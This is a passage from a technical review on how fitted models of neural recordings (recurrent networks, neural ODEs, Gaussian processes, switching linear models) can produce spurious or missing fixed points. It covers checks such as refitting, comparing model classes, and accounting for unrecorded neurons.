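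On a harder system, a pendulum above three magnets, Norton and colleagues trained a network of 2,500 units on one basin. It predicted the correct magnet for about 67% of starting states, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the last observed position. Only 9 of 90,000 predicted trajectories went to a spurious attractor. But in one of the two unseen basins, the network had a small cycle at roughly the location of the pendulum's stable fixed point. Norton and colleagues have no theory yet of why their method extrapolates, but they suggest that fitting the readout with a penalty on large weights may favor simple flows.

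Reservoir computers can also contain attractors that nobody trained them to have. *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020) reports such "untrained attractors" in networks trained to imitate several chaotic attractors at once, and *Seeing double with a multifunctional reservoir computer* (2023) reports more in networks whose training orbits overlap. A search for fixed points will return untrained fixed points along with the rest.

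### Assumptions that make extrapolation work

Extrapolation can succeed when the researcher knows the form of the equations. In SINDy, a method for deriving equations from data, the researcher supplies a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and xy, and a regression selects a few of them. Göring and colleagues prove that if the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin is usually enough to determine the flow in all of them. The exception is a trajectory that satisfies an algebraic equation built from the library's terms. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, x² + y² − 1 is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to the equations leaves the trajectory unchanged. In their example of a system with two cycles, SINDy recovered the flow from a trajectory that included one cycle but not from the other cycle, which satisfies such an equation.

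A library without the right terms offers no such guarantee. When Göring and colleagues removed the cubic term, SINDy's model of the Duffing oscillator was accurate only near the data. They think a polynomial library is probably wrong for the brain, and warn that a very large library would not help, because the data would no longer determine the coefficients.

Even with the right library, a fit needs extremely precise data. With δ = x − 1, the cubic flow is −2δ − 3δ² − δ³. The other two fixed points depend on the coefficient of δ³, and that term contributes only 0.001 to the magnitude of the flow at x = 1.1. If a fit gets the other coefficients exactly right but overestimates this one by more than 12.5%, both of the other fixed points disappear. At x = 1.1, a 12.5% overestimate changes the flow, which has magnitude 0.231, by about 0.0001, and no neural recording could detect that difference.

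Sometimes researchers already know where a fixed point is. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*, split a network's output weights into a part that the known fixed points determine and a part that training can adjust, so the fixed points hold exactly throughout training. They tested this on a model of two competing species with four fixed points. Near those points, the constrained network was more accurate with 200 samples than unconstrained networks were with 50,000. But a researcher studying a brain circuit is trying to find out where the fixed points are, and the method would preserve an incorrect one as exactly as a correct one.

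### Measuring the distance to the data

Without reliable equations, a researcher has to check whether the recorded activity came near the fixed point. It is safer to measure this distance in firing rates, because distances in latent space depend on the choice of coordinates. The measurement is the distance from the firing rates predicted at the fixed point to the nearest recorded activity, usually represented by smoothed or inferred rates because single-trial spike counts are noisy. It can be compared with the typical distance between a recorded state and the nearest state from a different trial. If the fixed point's distance is much larger, the fixed point lies outside the data. Only activity recorded under the same input should count.

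In *JEDI*, the fitted model of monkey motor cortex had stable fixed points that clustered by reach direction, and the recorded trajectories ended at them as the monkey finished reaching. This is good evidence that activity slows down there, but weaker evidence about the Jacobian, because trajectories that arrive along one path barely constrain the flow in other directions. If every trial arrived from the same side, it would be hard to tell an attractor from a saddle unless noise pushed some trials off the path.

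If a fixed point lies away from the data only along a latent direction that the readout ignores, comparing firing rates won't reveal the distance. The researcher should therefore also measure the distance in latent space, remembering that the encoder determines where the data lie there.

A fixed point far from the data can still belong to the system. In a smooth flow with two variables, every closed orbit has at least one fixed point inside it, so a sustained oscillation is evidence for a fixed point that the activity never visits. This need not hold with three variables, because adding a third variable that increases everywhere except on the orbit removes the fixed point and leaves the oscillation unchanged.

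### Refitting the model

Training barely constrains the flow far from the data, so models trained from different random starting weights should often disagree there. *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data* (2026) reports such disagreement for extrapolation over a parameter, though not over states. Networks with the same training data and very similar losses made significantly different predictions outside the training range.

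A researcher can fit the model many times, from different random seeds and on different subsets of the data, and match the fixed points across fits by their firing rates. The useful numbers are the share of fits that contain each fixed point and how much its eigenvalues vary between fits. It's better to leave out whole task conditions than random trials, because the remaining trials of a condition usually follow the same paths as the missing ones. If a fixed point disappears whenever a particular condition is missing, the evidence for it comes from that condition.

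If the fits disagree about a fixed point, the data do not determine it, but even a fixed point they agree on may be wrong. Straight lines fitted to data near x = 1, for example, would all have a single fixed point in almost the same place and miss the other two. Flexible networks can share a bias as well. Göring and colleagues found that untrained recurrent networks with the small initial weights in common use all had just one attractor, a fixed point. Larger initial weights gave richer dynamics but made the networks almost impossible to train. An ensemble of networks that start with small weights may therefore agree on too few attractors. Models can also all miss unstable fixed points, as they did with those of the simulated Rössler and Lorenz systems.

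An ensemble may also agree on a fixed point that the system doesn't have. Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, fitted a model to activity in the frontal cortex of mice waiting to lick left or right. The fit supported the two-attractor mechanism that earlier work had proposed for this area, but one fixed point that appeared consistently across random seeds seemed to be erroneous. Rosinski and colleagues suggest that 59 neurons and 163 trials may have been too little data to locate fixed points reliably. Refitting with new seeds can't correct an error that comes from the data or from assumptions that all the fits share.

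### Putting uncertainty on the fixed point

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. When it models the flow, it gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every state, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data. *Learning interpretable continuous-time models of latent stochastic dynamical systems* (Duncker, Bohner and colleagues, 2019) makes the fixed points parameters of such a model. The researcher specifies more fixed points than the system probably has. Training then finds a location and a Jacobian for each one, and a variance that measures the uncertainty about whether the flow is zero there. A fixed point with a large variance has almost no effect on the fitted flow.

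Duncker and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with three fixed points, giving the model four. Only the extra one ended up with high uncertainty. They also simulated 50 neurons driven by a system with one fixed point and gave the model three. The extra points either became more uncertain or moved to regions with little or no data, so a small variance is reassuring only if the point also lies near the data. In this simulation they held the readout at its true value, which is unknown in a real recording. The variance does not measure uncertainty in the fixed point's position, because training returns a single best location.

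Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that the fitted flow can have fixed points besides those the researcher specified. They calculate, for any state, the probability that every component of the flow is within some tolerance of zero. This is safer than searching for zeros of the average flow, because the average flow of a standard Gaussian process returns to zero far from any data. Suppose that the flow has two components, both zero on average at each of two states, and the tolerance is 0.1. At the first state, each component has a standard deviation of 1, and the probability that both are within the tolerance is below 1%. At the second, each has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the probability is about 91%. Only the second state is a good candidate for a fixed point, although the average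 flow is zero at both.

In a simulation with 30 trials, the states to which Hu and colleagues' method gave a high probability of being fixed points overlapped with the true fixed points. A Gaussian process with a standard smoothness prior had an extra fixed point outside the region the trajectories had visited. Hu and colleagues also reanalysed one of the recordings from which Nair and colleagues had inferred a line attractor for aggression. It covered 104 neurons from one mouse over about 343 seconds. They found a band of probable slow points where the earlier analysis had placed the line attractor. This is better evidence than a single fit with no measure of uncertainty, but both analyses used the same data and assumed four roughly linear regimes. The probabilities depend on that assumption, and Hu and colleagues warn that approximate fitting methods like theirs tend to understate uncertainty.

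### Recording from other starting states

If a fixed point lies far from the data, the best remedy is to record more activity near it by adding conditions in which the trajectories start elsewhere. Before refitting the model with the new data, the researcher can test its extrapolation by using it to predict the new trials.

Ambiguous stimuli are especially useful for finding saddles. Rosinski and colleagues simulated a network of spiking neurons that chose between left and right. The activity moved quickly to one of two attractors when the evidence was strong, but when it was weak, the activity moved further along the boundary between the two basins before random fluctuations pushed it to one side. Trials with weak evidence therefore provide data near a saddle, a region the activity might never reach in an experiment with only easy trials. Repellers are harder to find, because only trials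 that start very close to them can reveal them.

Data from new conditions can also mislead, because a different stimulus may change the input to the circuit and so move its fixed points. A model that ignores this change may combine the flows under the two inputs and acquire a fixed point that exists under neither. Some states may be unreachable through any task the animal can perform, and the experimenter can then test the prediction only by pushing the circuit there directly.

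## Checking for artifacts of the model class and of training

A fixed point can appear in every refit because the recordings support it or because the model's equations require it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know which fixed points a class of model must have and which it can't have. Training also favors some fixed points over others.

### Fixed points built into the equations

Many recurrent networks follow the equation

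dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x).

Here x lists the activity of the units, W holds the connection weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1 that acts on each unit separately. Changing the sign of x changes the sign of tanh(x), and therefore of the whole right-hand side, so if x* is a fixed point, −x* is too. The origin is always a fixed point. The Jacobian at x* is −I + WD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − tanh²(x*ᵢ). These entries don't depend on the sign of x*, so the Jacobian has the same eigenvalues at x* and −x*.

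With a single unit and W = 1.5, the fixed points are 0, with eigenvalue 0.5, and about 1.29 and −1.29, both with eigenvalue −0.61. Suppose the recorded circuit follows dx/dt = −(x − 1.29), which has one fixed point, and all the data lie near it. The one-unit network can have a fixed point at 1.29 only if W is about 1.5, which also produces the fixed points at 0 and −1.29. Its time constant near 1.29 is also wrong, about 1.65 instead of 1. A larger network of this kind could correct the time constant, but it would still have the false attractor at −1.29, and data near 1.29 would provide no evidence against it.

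Adding a constant b, called a bias, to the right-hand side breaks the symmetry. With W = 0 and b = 1.29, the one-unit network matches the circuit exactly and has one fixed point. With W = 1.5, however, the false attractor on the negative side persists until b exceeds about 0.21. A constant input acts like a bias, so a network without a bias has the mirrored fixed points only when its input is zero. If the readout is exponential, a neuron that fires at three times its baseline rate at x* fires at a third of its baseline rate at −x*, so the researcher can check whether the recordings ever contain this inverted pattern.

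Herteux and Räth (2020), in *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks*, found this problem in a popular kind of reservoir computer with tanh units and no bias. They proved that training it on data with all signs reversed gives the same weights, so the network learns an inverted copy of the attractor along with the original. They trained such networks on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and in 82% of 1,000 predictions of 500,000 steps each, the state jumped to the inverted copy at least once. When they shifted the data to have a mean of zero, as researchers routinely do with neural data, the two attractors overlapped, and the networks' forecasts stayed accurate for only about 90 steps instead of 400.

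*Robust Optimization and Validation of Echo State Networks for learning chaotic dynamics* (2021) describes the inverted attractor as a solution of the network but not of the dynamical system. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) recommends adding biases to fix this. Herteux and Räth found that a constant bias in the output did not fully remove the inverted attractor, but shifting the input or adding squared terms to the readout did.

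Some model classes have a built-in fixed point even with a bias. At each step, a GRU takes a weighted average of its old state and a proposed new state whose entries lie between −1 and 1. If all entries of the old state lie in that range, so do all entries of the next one. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from such a box to itself has at least one fixed point. A GRU with constant input therefore always has a fixed point, even if it was fitted to a system that drifts forever and has none. The same argument applies to the tanh network above, with or without a bias. For these classes, the existence of a fixed point is not evidence about the circuit, although the firing rates and eigenvalues at that point may be. A neural ODE need not have a fixed point, because its flow can point the same way everywhere.

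Other classes limit how many fixed points a model can have. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with P of these units therefore divides its state space into at most 2^P regions, and its dynamics are linear within each one. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, point out that each region contains at most one isolated fixed point. A model with two ReLU units can have at most four isolated fixed points, so it will miss at least one if the system has five.

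Training can miss the fixed points even when the network has enough units. Tamura and Tanaka report that in some of their tasks, training the smallest sufficient network directly rarely succeeded. They had more success when they trained a larger network, made some of its ReLU units linear without merging regions that contained different fixed points, and then trained it again. This is a sensible way to simplify a good model, but it is designed to preserve all of the larger network's fixed points, including any false ones.

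The choice of unit also affects which solution training reaches. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) compares tanh and ReLU networks trained on a task. Some of the tanh networks developed limit cycles, which are repeating orbits, but none of the ReLU networks did. Some ReLU networks had nonzero fixed points with a saddle at the origin, as some tanh networks did. Others had a stable origin with large temporary growth around it, which was uncommon in the tanh networks. None of these networks was fitted to recordings, but fitting a model to recordings also requires choosing a unit.

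### Recurrent networks compared with neural ODEs

In 2022, Versteeg and colleagues measured how much the class of dynamics matters by simulating three chaotic systems whose true dynamics are known. These were the Arneodo, Rössler and Lorenz systems, which have three variables each. For each system, they combined the variables with random weights to drive 10 simulated neurons, used an exponential to get firing rates, and drew spike counts from a Poisson distribution. This gave 1,600 segments of 70 time bins, of which they kept a fifth for validation. The neurons fired 1.6 to 1.9 spikes per bin on average, far more than most real neurons fire in 10 or 20 ms, so the test was easy in this respect.

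They then fitted two kinds of model that differed only in their dynamics. One updated the latent state with a GRU, whose number of units sets both the number of latent variables and the complexity of the flow that the model can represent. The other was a neural ODE whose feedforward network always had 128 hidden units, so the flow could be complicated even with few latent variables.

Versteeg and colleagues scored the fits with two measures. Rate R² compares the true firing rates y with the inferred rates ŷ. For each neuron it equals

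1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the neuron's mean rate and the sums run over time, and the score is the average over neurons. State R² is the fraction of the variance in the model's latent variables that an affine function of the true latent variables can explain. It falls when the model contains activity that the true system lacks. For example, suppose that a model has two latent variables of equal variance, one identical to the true variable and one unrelated to it, which has no effect on the rates. Its rate R² is 1, but its state R² is 0.5.

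The direction of the regression matters, because predicting the true variables from the model's would not reveal the unrelated variable. State R² is not enough by itself either, because a model that captures only one of three true variables can score close to 1. A good model needs a high score on both measures, but neither can be computed for real recordings, where the true rates and latent variables are unknown.

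On the Arneodo system, the GRU needed 10 latent variables to match the reconstruction of a neural ODE with three. The GRU's highest state R² was 0.69, with 50 latent variables, while the neural ODE reached 0.94 with three. The neural ODE's score was slightly lower with five latent variables and declined gradually beyond that. Neural ODEs with three latent variables also had the highest state R² on the Rössler and Lorenz systems. In further tests with 100 neurons, including tests on two systems with 10 variables, the neural ODEs again needed fewer latent variables than the GRUs.

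Versteeg and colleagues searched each model for fixed points, starting from 1,024 states on its inferred trajectories. Every model that reconstructed the activity well had three fixed points for the Arneodo and Lorenz systems and one for the Rössler system. In a comparison of eigenvalues, the neural ODEs with three latent variables matched the true fixed points well overall. The GRUs with three latent variables did not fit the data adequately, and some of their fixed points had growing oscillations where the true ones had decaying oscillations.

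The GRUs with 10 or 25 latent variables fitted well but had many extra attracting directions at their fixed points. These allowed the model to start a trial far from the true trajectories and then move towards them, which produced long tails that the true system doesn't have. Neural ODEs with 10 latent variables had a milder fault, as their fixed points tended to have extra decaying oscillations. If a GRU fitted to a recording had these extra attracting directions, a researcher might report that the circuit corrects errors along many directions when the correction came from the surplus GRU units.

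The models had the wrong number of fixed points for one system, the Rössler system. Its equations give two, one close to the origin and one at about (5.7, −28.5, 28.5), far from the trajectories. No model had the distant one. All the models also had trouble with the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approach. A better architecture did not make up for the lack of data near these points.

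Versteeg and colleagues then removed parts of the neural ODE to find out why it did better. Rate R² fell by similar, large amounts when they had the network predict the next state from scratch instead of a change to the old state, or when they replaced the feedforward network with the single layer of an ordinary recurrent network. Updating in steps of one bin instead of in continuous time made little difference. The advantage therefore comes from a flexible flow in few dimensions and from the assumption that a state will be close to the previous one. These are reasonable assumptions for a smooth system recorded in short bins, though all three systems satisfy them.

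The equations of the Arneodo system don't change when all three variables change sign, so its fixed points are mirror images of each other. A network without biases would have this symmetry by accident, so testing it on the Arneodo system would not reveal the false attractors it produces for an asymmetric circuit.

### The effect of the readout

In their 2023 experiment, Versteeg and colleagues kept the neural ODE and changed the readout. They used the Arneodo system again but passed the activity of 12 simulated neurons through sigmoid functions, some almost linear and some close to a step. They compared three readouts, each followed by an exponential: a weighted sum, a feedforward network, and the approximately injective readout described earlier. They trained 75 models, with five random seeds for each readout at each of five latent dimensions.

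With three latent variables, the mean state R² was 0.70 for the weighted-sum readout, 0.89 for the feedforward network and 0.93 for the injective readout. When the models had more latent variables than the system, the feedforward readout's score dropped quickly and the injective readout's stayed high. In another test, the activity was a weighted sum of the latent variables, so a weighted-sum readout could in principle recover it exactly. Yet models with this readout and 10 latent variables used only about four directions of the latent space to predict activity, and the other six or so had no effect on the predicted rates.

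With three latent variables, the weighted-sum and injective-readout models both had three fixed points in roughly the right places. The injective readout gave accurate eigenvalues for all three, but the weighted sum missed the rotation around the central one. The feedforward readout did about as well as the injective one at this dimension. A researcher who wrongly assumed a weighted sum would therefore have reported the right number of fixed points but the wrong dynamics around one of them.

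More recent comparisons of fixed points tend to be less strict than these two. *JEDI* projects the true and inferred fixed points of a network trained on a memory task onto a few dimensions of the activity, then compares them only qualitatively. Fixed points that are far apart can overlap in such a projection.

Rosinski and colleagues fitted their Gaussian process model to 50 simulated neurons driven by the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system with an unstable fixed point inside a cycle. The fitted model had a fixed point consistent with the true one. But a cycle in a smooth two-variable flow always encloses a fixed point, so only the fixed point's type and eigenvalues tested the method.

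### False oscillations between linear rules

In a switching linear model, the flow can change abruptly at the boundary between two rules. The earlier example, dx/dt = x − x³, has attractors at 1 and −1 and an unstable fixed point at 0. A model with two rules could use −2(x − 1) for positive x and −2(x + 1) for negative x. This model has both attractors in exactly the right places, with the right eigenvalues. But at x = 0 its flow jumps from −2 to 2, while the true flow passes smoothly through zero. Solving for the fixed points of each rule therefore gives the two attractors but not the unstable fixed point that separates them.

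When the rules on both sides push the state towards the boundary, the model oscillates. Suppose the flow is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, and the model moves in time steps of 0.1. A state that starts at 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Neither rule on its own produces an oscillation or has a fixed point.

Hu and colleagues saw such artifacts in a switching linear model fitted to 50 simulated neurons. Two rotating flows, one clockwise and one counterclockwise, drove the neurons and blended smoothly into each other. The model had the correct number of rules and latent variables, but when they ran it forwards, its state switched back and forth between the two rules near the boundary, which did not happen in the true system. It also located the boundary and the fixed points less accurately than their own method did.

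Their method replaces the abrupt switch with a smooth one, using a Gaussian process whose flow at each state is a weighted average of linear rules. The weights change gradually from one region to the next. In the two-rule example, the weights at x = 0 are equal, so the flows of 2 and −2 cancel and the missing fixed point reappears.

The eigenvalue at this fixed point is 1/τ − 2, where τ sets how gradual the change is. It equals the true value of 1 if τ = 1/3, but it is 8 if τ = 0.1. Fitting estimates τ along with the rest of the model, so the estimate of how fast activity leaves this fixed point is reliable only if there are data near the boundary. The smooth method also takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, and Hu and colleagues say it is difficult to fit with more than three latent variables.

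### What training adds

The same architecture can have different fixed points depending on how it is trained. Most researchers penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. In the one-unit tanh network, W = 1.05 gives two attractors, at about 0.39 and −0.39, and an unstable fixed point at 0. If a penalty reduces W by about 10%, to 0.95, the attractors disappear, the origin becomes stable, and the circuit loses both memories.

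A penalty on parameter size lengthens memory in a neural ODE but shortens it in a tanh network. The neural ODE's output is the rate of change, so shrinking all its parameters slows the flow everywhere and makes slow points more common. In the tanh network, the term −x remains when W shrinks, so activity decays faster. A long time constant that appears in a heavily penalized neural ODE but not in a tanh network may therefore be an effect of the penalty.

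The length of the training sequences also matters. In 2022, Versteeg and colleagues first trained their neural ODEs on the start of each segment, then added a few bins at a time to avoid "dynamical collapse to the origin". Presumably, a model that can't yet follow a long trajectory can improve its fit by settling into a constant state with average firing rates, which would be an attractor caused by a failure of training. On the Arneodo system, using full-length sequences from the start of training had only a mild effect on rate R², but the effect may be larger for a recording with fewer spikes.

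### Choosing a model by its predictions

Researchers who fit many models usually keep the one that best predicts data it was not trained on. This guards against some errors, but it can select a model with false fixed points.

Versteeg and colleagues ran into the problem with both simulated and real data. For the Lorenz system, neural ODEs with five or 10 latent variables scored better on validation spikes than those with the correct three. They suspect that the extra variables help correct small errors in the starting state, which grow quickly in a chaotic system. On recordings from a monkey's motor and premotor cortex, they scored models by how well they predicted the spikes of 35 neurons left out of the input. Their injective model with 10 latent variables scored 0.333 bits per spike, compared with 0.287 for a neural ODE that had 25 latent variables and a weighted-sum readout. But a recurrent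 network with 100 latent variables scored higher than both. Choosing by this score would have selected the kind of model that had produced the most spurious activity in their simulations.

In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) studied this problem with an easily interpreted model. Its one latent variable moves like a ball on a hilly surface, pushed by random noise, and the neurons' firing rates depend on the ball's position. The bottoms of the valleys are attractors, and the tops of the hills between them are unstable fixed points. Training gradually reshapes the surface to make the observed spikes more probable.

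When Genkin and Engel fitted a model to simulated data, the fitted surface approached the true shape partway through training and then developed extra valleys and hills. The validation score rose quickly and then stayed almost level, so models with quite different surfaces predicted new spikes about equally well. When they repeated the simulation with new samples from the same system, the model with the best validation score was close to the truth on some samples and had false features on others. Common forms of regularization did not solve the problem.

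A model with a false feature can easily score better than the true model on validation data. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second and the false feature leads the model to predict 22. Ten seconds of validation data will contain 200 spikes on average. The wrong model will score better if the neuron fires 210 or more, which happens about a quarter of the time. A false fixed point may affect the predicted rates only during the short periods when activity passes near it, so the chance of error is often higher.

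Genkin and Engel instead split the data in half, fit each half separately, and compare the two models at equal complexity, a measure of how much structure the surface gives to the latent paths. The two surfaces agree up to some complexity, then diverge because each model is fitting the noise in its own half. Genkin and Engel keep the most complex surfaces that still agree. For spikes from monkey visual cortex, this rule gave a surface with two valleys, whereas the models with the best validation scores differed between the halves. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* extends the rule to activity whose statistics change during a trial.

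Agreement between separate fits can be strong evidence when the data sets differ more than two halves of a recording do. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, fitted a model of this type to each neuron separately while two monkeys judged the dominant color of a checkerboard. The fits converged for 184 of 216 neurons. Although the neurons' average firing rates looked very different, the surfaces were similar, with a slope towards the correct choice and a single hill in the way of the incorrect one. The average correlation between neurons' surfaces was 0.86 in one monkey and 0.88 in the other. Noise would be unlikely to produce the same false hill in so many neurons, but the assumption of a single latent variable could produce one in all of them.

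Another approach favors smooth activity in both the model and the selection score. *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data* reports that this recovered the structure of two synthetic data sets most faithfully, while selection by validation loss did not reliably avoid false features. This approach works if the true latent activity is smooth, but it could remove a real fast component.

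### Refitting with a different class

To check for these artifacts, the researcher fits the recording with at least two model classes that have different built-in fixed points, and keeps only the results they share. Within each class, the researcher varies the latent dimension, the strength of regularization and the random seed. *Learning Generalizable Reconstruction of High-Dimensional Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that structured latent models can be sensitive to the first two, and also to the settings of teacher forcing, which replaces the model's state with values from the data at intervals during training. The table lists some common modeling choices, how each can affect the fixed points, and a change that would reveal the effect.

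| Modeling choice | Effect it can have | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|
| tanh units without a bias | A mirror image of every fixed point | Add a bias to the dynamics |
| GRU or tanh network | At least one fixed point, whatever the data | Fit a neural ODE |
| Few ReLU units | Too few fixed points | Add ReLU units |
| Switching linear rules | Missing fixed points or false oscillations at boundaries | Blend the rules smoothly |
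| Surplus latent variables | Extra attracting directions or decaying oscillations | Reduce the latent dimension |
| Strong penalty on weights | Fewer attractors or longer time constants, depending on the class | Weaken the penalty |

Only fits that reproduce the recording about equally well should count in a comparison of model classes. The GRU with three latent variables differed from the neural ODE on the Arneodo system, but it fitted the data poorly, so the difference was no reason to doubt the neural ODE. The researcher matches fixed points across classes by their firing rates, as with refits of a single class.

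Each property has to be checked separately. In the 2023 experiment, the number and approximate positions of the fixed points persisted when the readout was changed, but the rotation around the central one did not. If the same thing happened with a recording, the researcher could report three fixed points but could not say whether the rotation belonged to the system. The computation required is modest. For their 2022 paper, Versteeg and colleagues trained 445 models in about 65 hours of GPU time, not counting the search for good training settings.

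However, all these classes may share a bias towards few dimensions. Researchers prefer models with few latent variables because they are easier to interpret and, in some cases, such as the method of Hu and colleagues, because larger ones need too much computation. If the circuit's dynamics have many dimensions, a GRU, a neural ODE and a Gaussian process could all give the same simple but wrong description of them.

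Suppose that activity near a fixed point decays along two strong directions but grows along a weak third direction at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. A disturbance of 0.001 along the weak direction then grows to only about 0.012 in a trial of five units. This may never rise above the noise, in which case every model with two latent variables will leave out the weak direction and have an attractor where the circuit has a saddle.

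There are good reasons for the preference. As Hu and colleagues note, activity during simple tasks has many fewer degrees of freedom than there are recorded neurons, and the simulations show that surplus latent variables do harm. But the true systems in Versteeg and colleagues' experiments had at most 10 variables, so these tests can't show what would happen with a circuit that has 50. The linear fits to prefrontal cortex mentioned earlier had many slowly decaying directions, which is a reason to take the possibility of such a circuit seriously.

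Raising the latent dimension only partly solves the problem, because a new direction at a fixed point may be real or an artifact of the extra variables. Comparing model classes helps, since the GRUs' extra variables produced mainly attracting directions and the neural ODEs' produced mainly decaying oscillations. A real slow direction should appear in both classes, with a similar time constant and a similar effect on firing rates. At least one model should also have about as many variables as the recording has reliable dimensions, even if it is only a linear model fitted near the fixed point. If that model has a growing direction that the small models lack, the fixed point should not be reported as an attractor.

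## Allowing for neurons that were not recorded

Comparing model classes can't reveal the influence of neurons that were not recorded. Even a recording of tens of thousands of neurons covers only a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits, as Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They simulated circuits whose equations they knew, fitted models to the activity of a few of the simulated neurons, and compared the models' dynamics with the circuits'. Some of the models reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly but had line attractors that the circuits lacked.

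### Two circuits that add up an input

Qian and colleagues began with two circuits that add up an input over time. Each has 500 neurons that follow

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

where z lists the neurons' activity, J holds the connection weights, u is the input and b sets how strongly the input reaches each neuron. Without connections, every neuron's activity would decay with time constant τ. Along an eigenvector of J with a real eigenvalue λ, the time constant becomes τ/(1 − λ), so it stays at τ if λ is 0 and is infinite if λ is 1. Times from here on are in units of τ.

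One circuit is a line attractor with one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 of 0.2, so one pattern of activity decays with a time constant of 1,000 units and all the others with a time constant of 1.25 units. Such a circuit needs precise weights because a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 changes the time constant a lot.

The other circuit is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next one. Every pattern decays with a time constant of 1, but the trace of the input survives by moving down the chain to the end. A chain of D patterns can therefore hold a memory for roughly D time units, although the dynamics are highly non-normal and all the eigenvalues of J are 0. Each pattern can involve all the neurons, so the recorded neurons need not fire in sequence. Qian and colleagues also connected every pattern to the last one, which made the activity approximately low-dimensional,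 like that of the line attractor.

They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit, or 25, for 50 time units, and fitted a linear model with five latent variables. They also gave the fitting procedure the true input, so it lacked only the activity of the other 475 neurons. Both fits were excellent. To read them, Qian and colleagues used a measure that Nair and colleagues had introduced in their study of aggression, the line attractor score:

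score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants of the fitted model. Nair and colleagues took a score above 1 to indicate an approximate line attractor. *Historical loss weakens competitive behavior by remodeling ventral hippocampal dynamics*, a study of mice, uses the same score and the same reading. Both of the fitted models scored above 6, which means that the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. The line attractor's true score is about 9.6. The chain's is 0, because all its time constants are equal.

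The model of the line attractor underestimated the longest time constant, but its flow resembled the circuit's. The model of the chain had a slow line that does not exist in the circuit. Qian and colleagues attribute this slow line to the model's small number of latent variables. Five latent variables that each decay with a time constant of 1 can form a chain that holds a memory for about five units. To reproduce activity that lasts much longer, the model needs an eigenvalue close to 1. Recording all 500 neurons would not remove this limit if the model still had only a few latent variables. Researchers usually choose the smallest latent dimension that captures a set share of the variance, and in these circuits that rule selects at most two.

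The score has other weaknesses unrelated to missing neurons. Time constants of 100 ms and 40 ms give a score of 1.3, although neither is long enough to hold a memory for one second. The usual formula for the time constant, |1/ln|λ||, also doesn't distinguish growth from decay. In a discrete-time model, eigenvalues of 0.999 and 1.001 both give time constants of about 1,000 bins, but activity shrinks with the first and grows with the second. Papers that report the score should therefore also report the eigenvalues.

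The chain becomes a less likely rival explanation the longer the memory lasts. If single neurons have a time constant of 40 ms, a chain needs about 30 patterns to bridge a delay of 1.2 seconds, which is easy to imagine in a cortical area. To hold a state for a minute, it needs about 1,500, each of which has to pass the signal on reliably. Slow chemical signals between neurons would reduce that number, but a chain is still less likely for a minute than for a second.

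### How a missing neuron becomes a false connection

To see where the error comes from, Qian and colleagues turned to linear circuits driven only by noise. Every neuron receives independent white noise of the same strength, which is a generous assumption, because the activity then explores all directions evenly. The fitted model has one unit per recorded neuron and the correct single-neuron time constant. With an unlimited recording, a regression that penalizes large weights gives the fitted weights

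Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹.

Here B holds the circuit's true weights, S is the covariance of its activity, P selects the recorded neurons, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If P selects every neuron and ρ shrinks to zero, Â equals B. With ρ = 0 and some neurons missing, the formula splits into two parts:

Â = B_rr + B_ru S_ur S_rr⁻¹.

B_rr contains the true weights among the recorded neurons, and B_ru contains the weights from unrecorded to recorded neurons. S_ur S_rr⁻¹ is the best linear prediction of the unrecorded activity from the recorded activity. Any input from unrecorded neurons that the recorded activity can linearly predict therefore appears in the regression as connections among the recorded neurons.

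The smallest chain has an upstream neuron a and a downstream neuron b:

da/dt = −a + noise
db/dt = −b + a + noise

Let the noise be such that a has a variance of 1. In the steady state, the covariance of a and b is constant, so −2 cov(a, b) + var(a) = 0 and the covariance is 1/2. The variance of b is also constant, so −2 var(b) + 2 cov(a, b) + 2 = 0 and the variance is 3/2. If we record only b, then B_rr is 0, B_ru is 1, and the fitted weight from b to itself is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. The circuit has no such connection. Qian and colleagues call it a "spurious autapse" in their slides (an autapse is a synapse from a neuron onto itself). The fitted model has a time constant of 1.5, although both neurons in the circuit have a time constant of 1.

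The same steps work for longer chains when we record only the last neuron. Its variance V equals 1 plus its covariance with the neuron before it, so the fitted eigenvalue is 1 − 1/V and the fitted time constant is V.

| Neurons in the chain | True eigenvalues | Fitted eigenvalue | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7/15 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 19/35 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.911 | 11.3 |
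| 500 | 0 | 0.960 | 25.2 |

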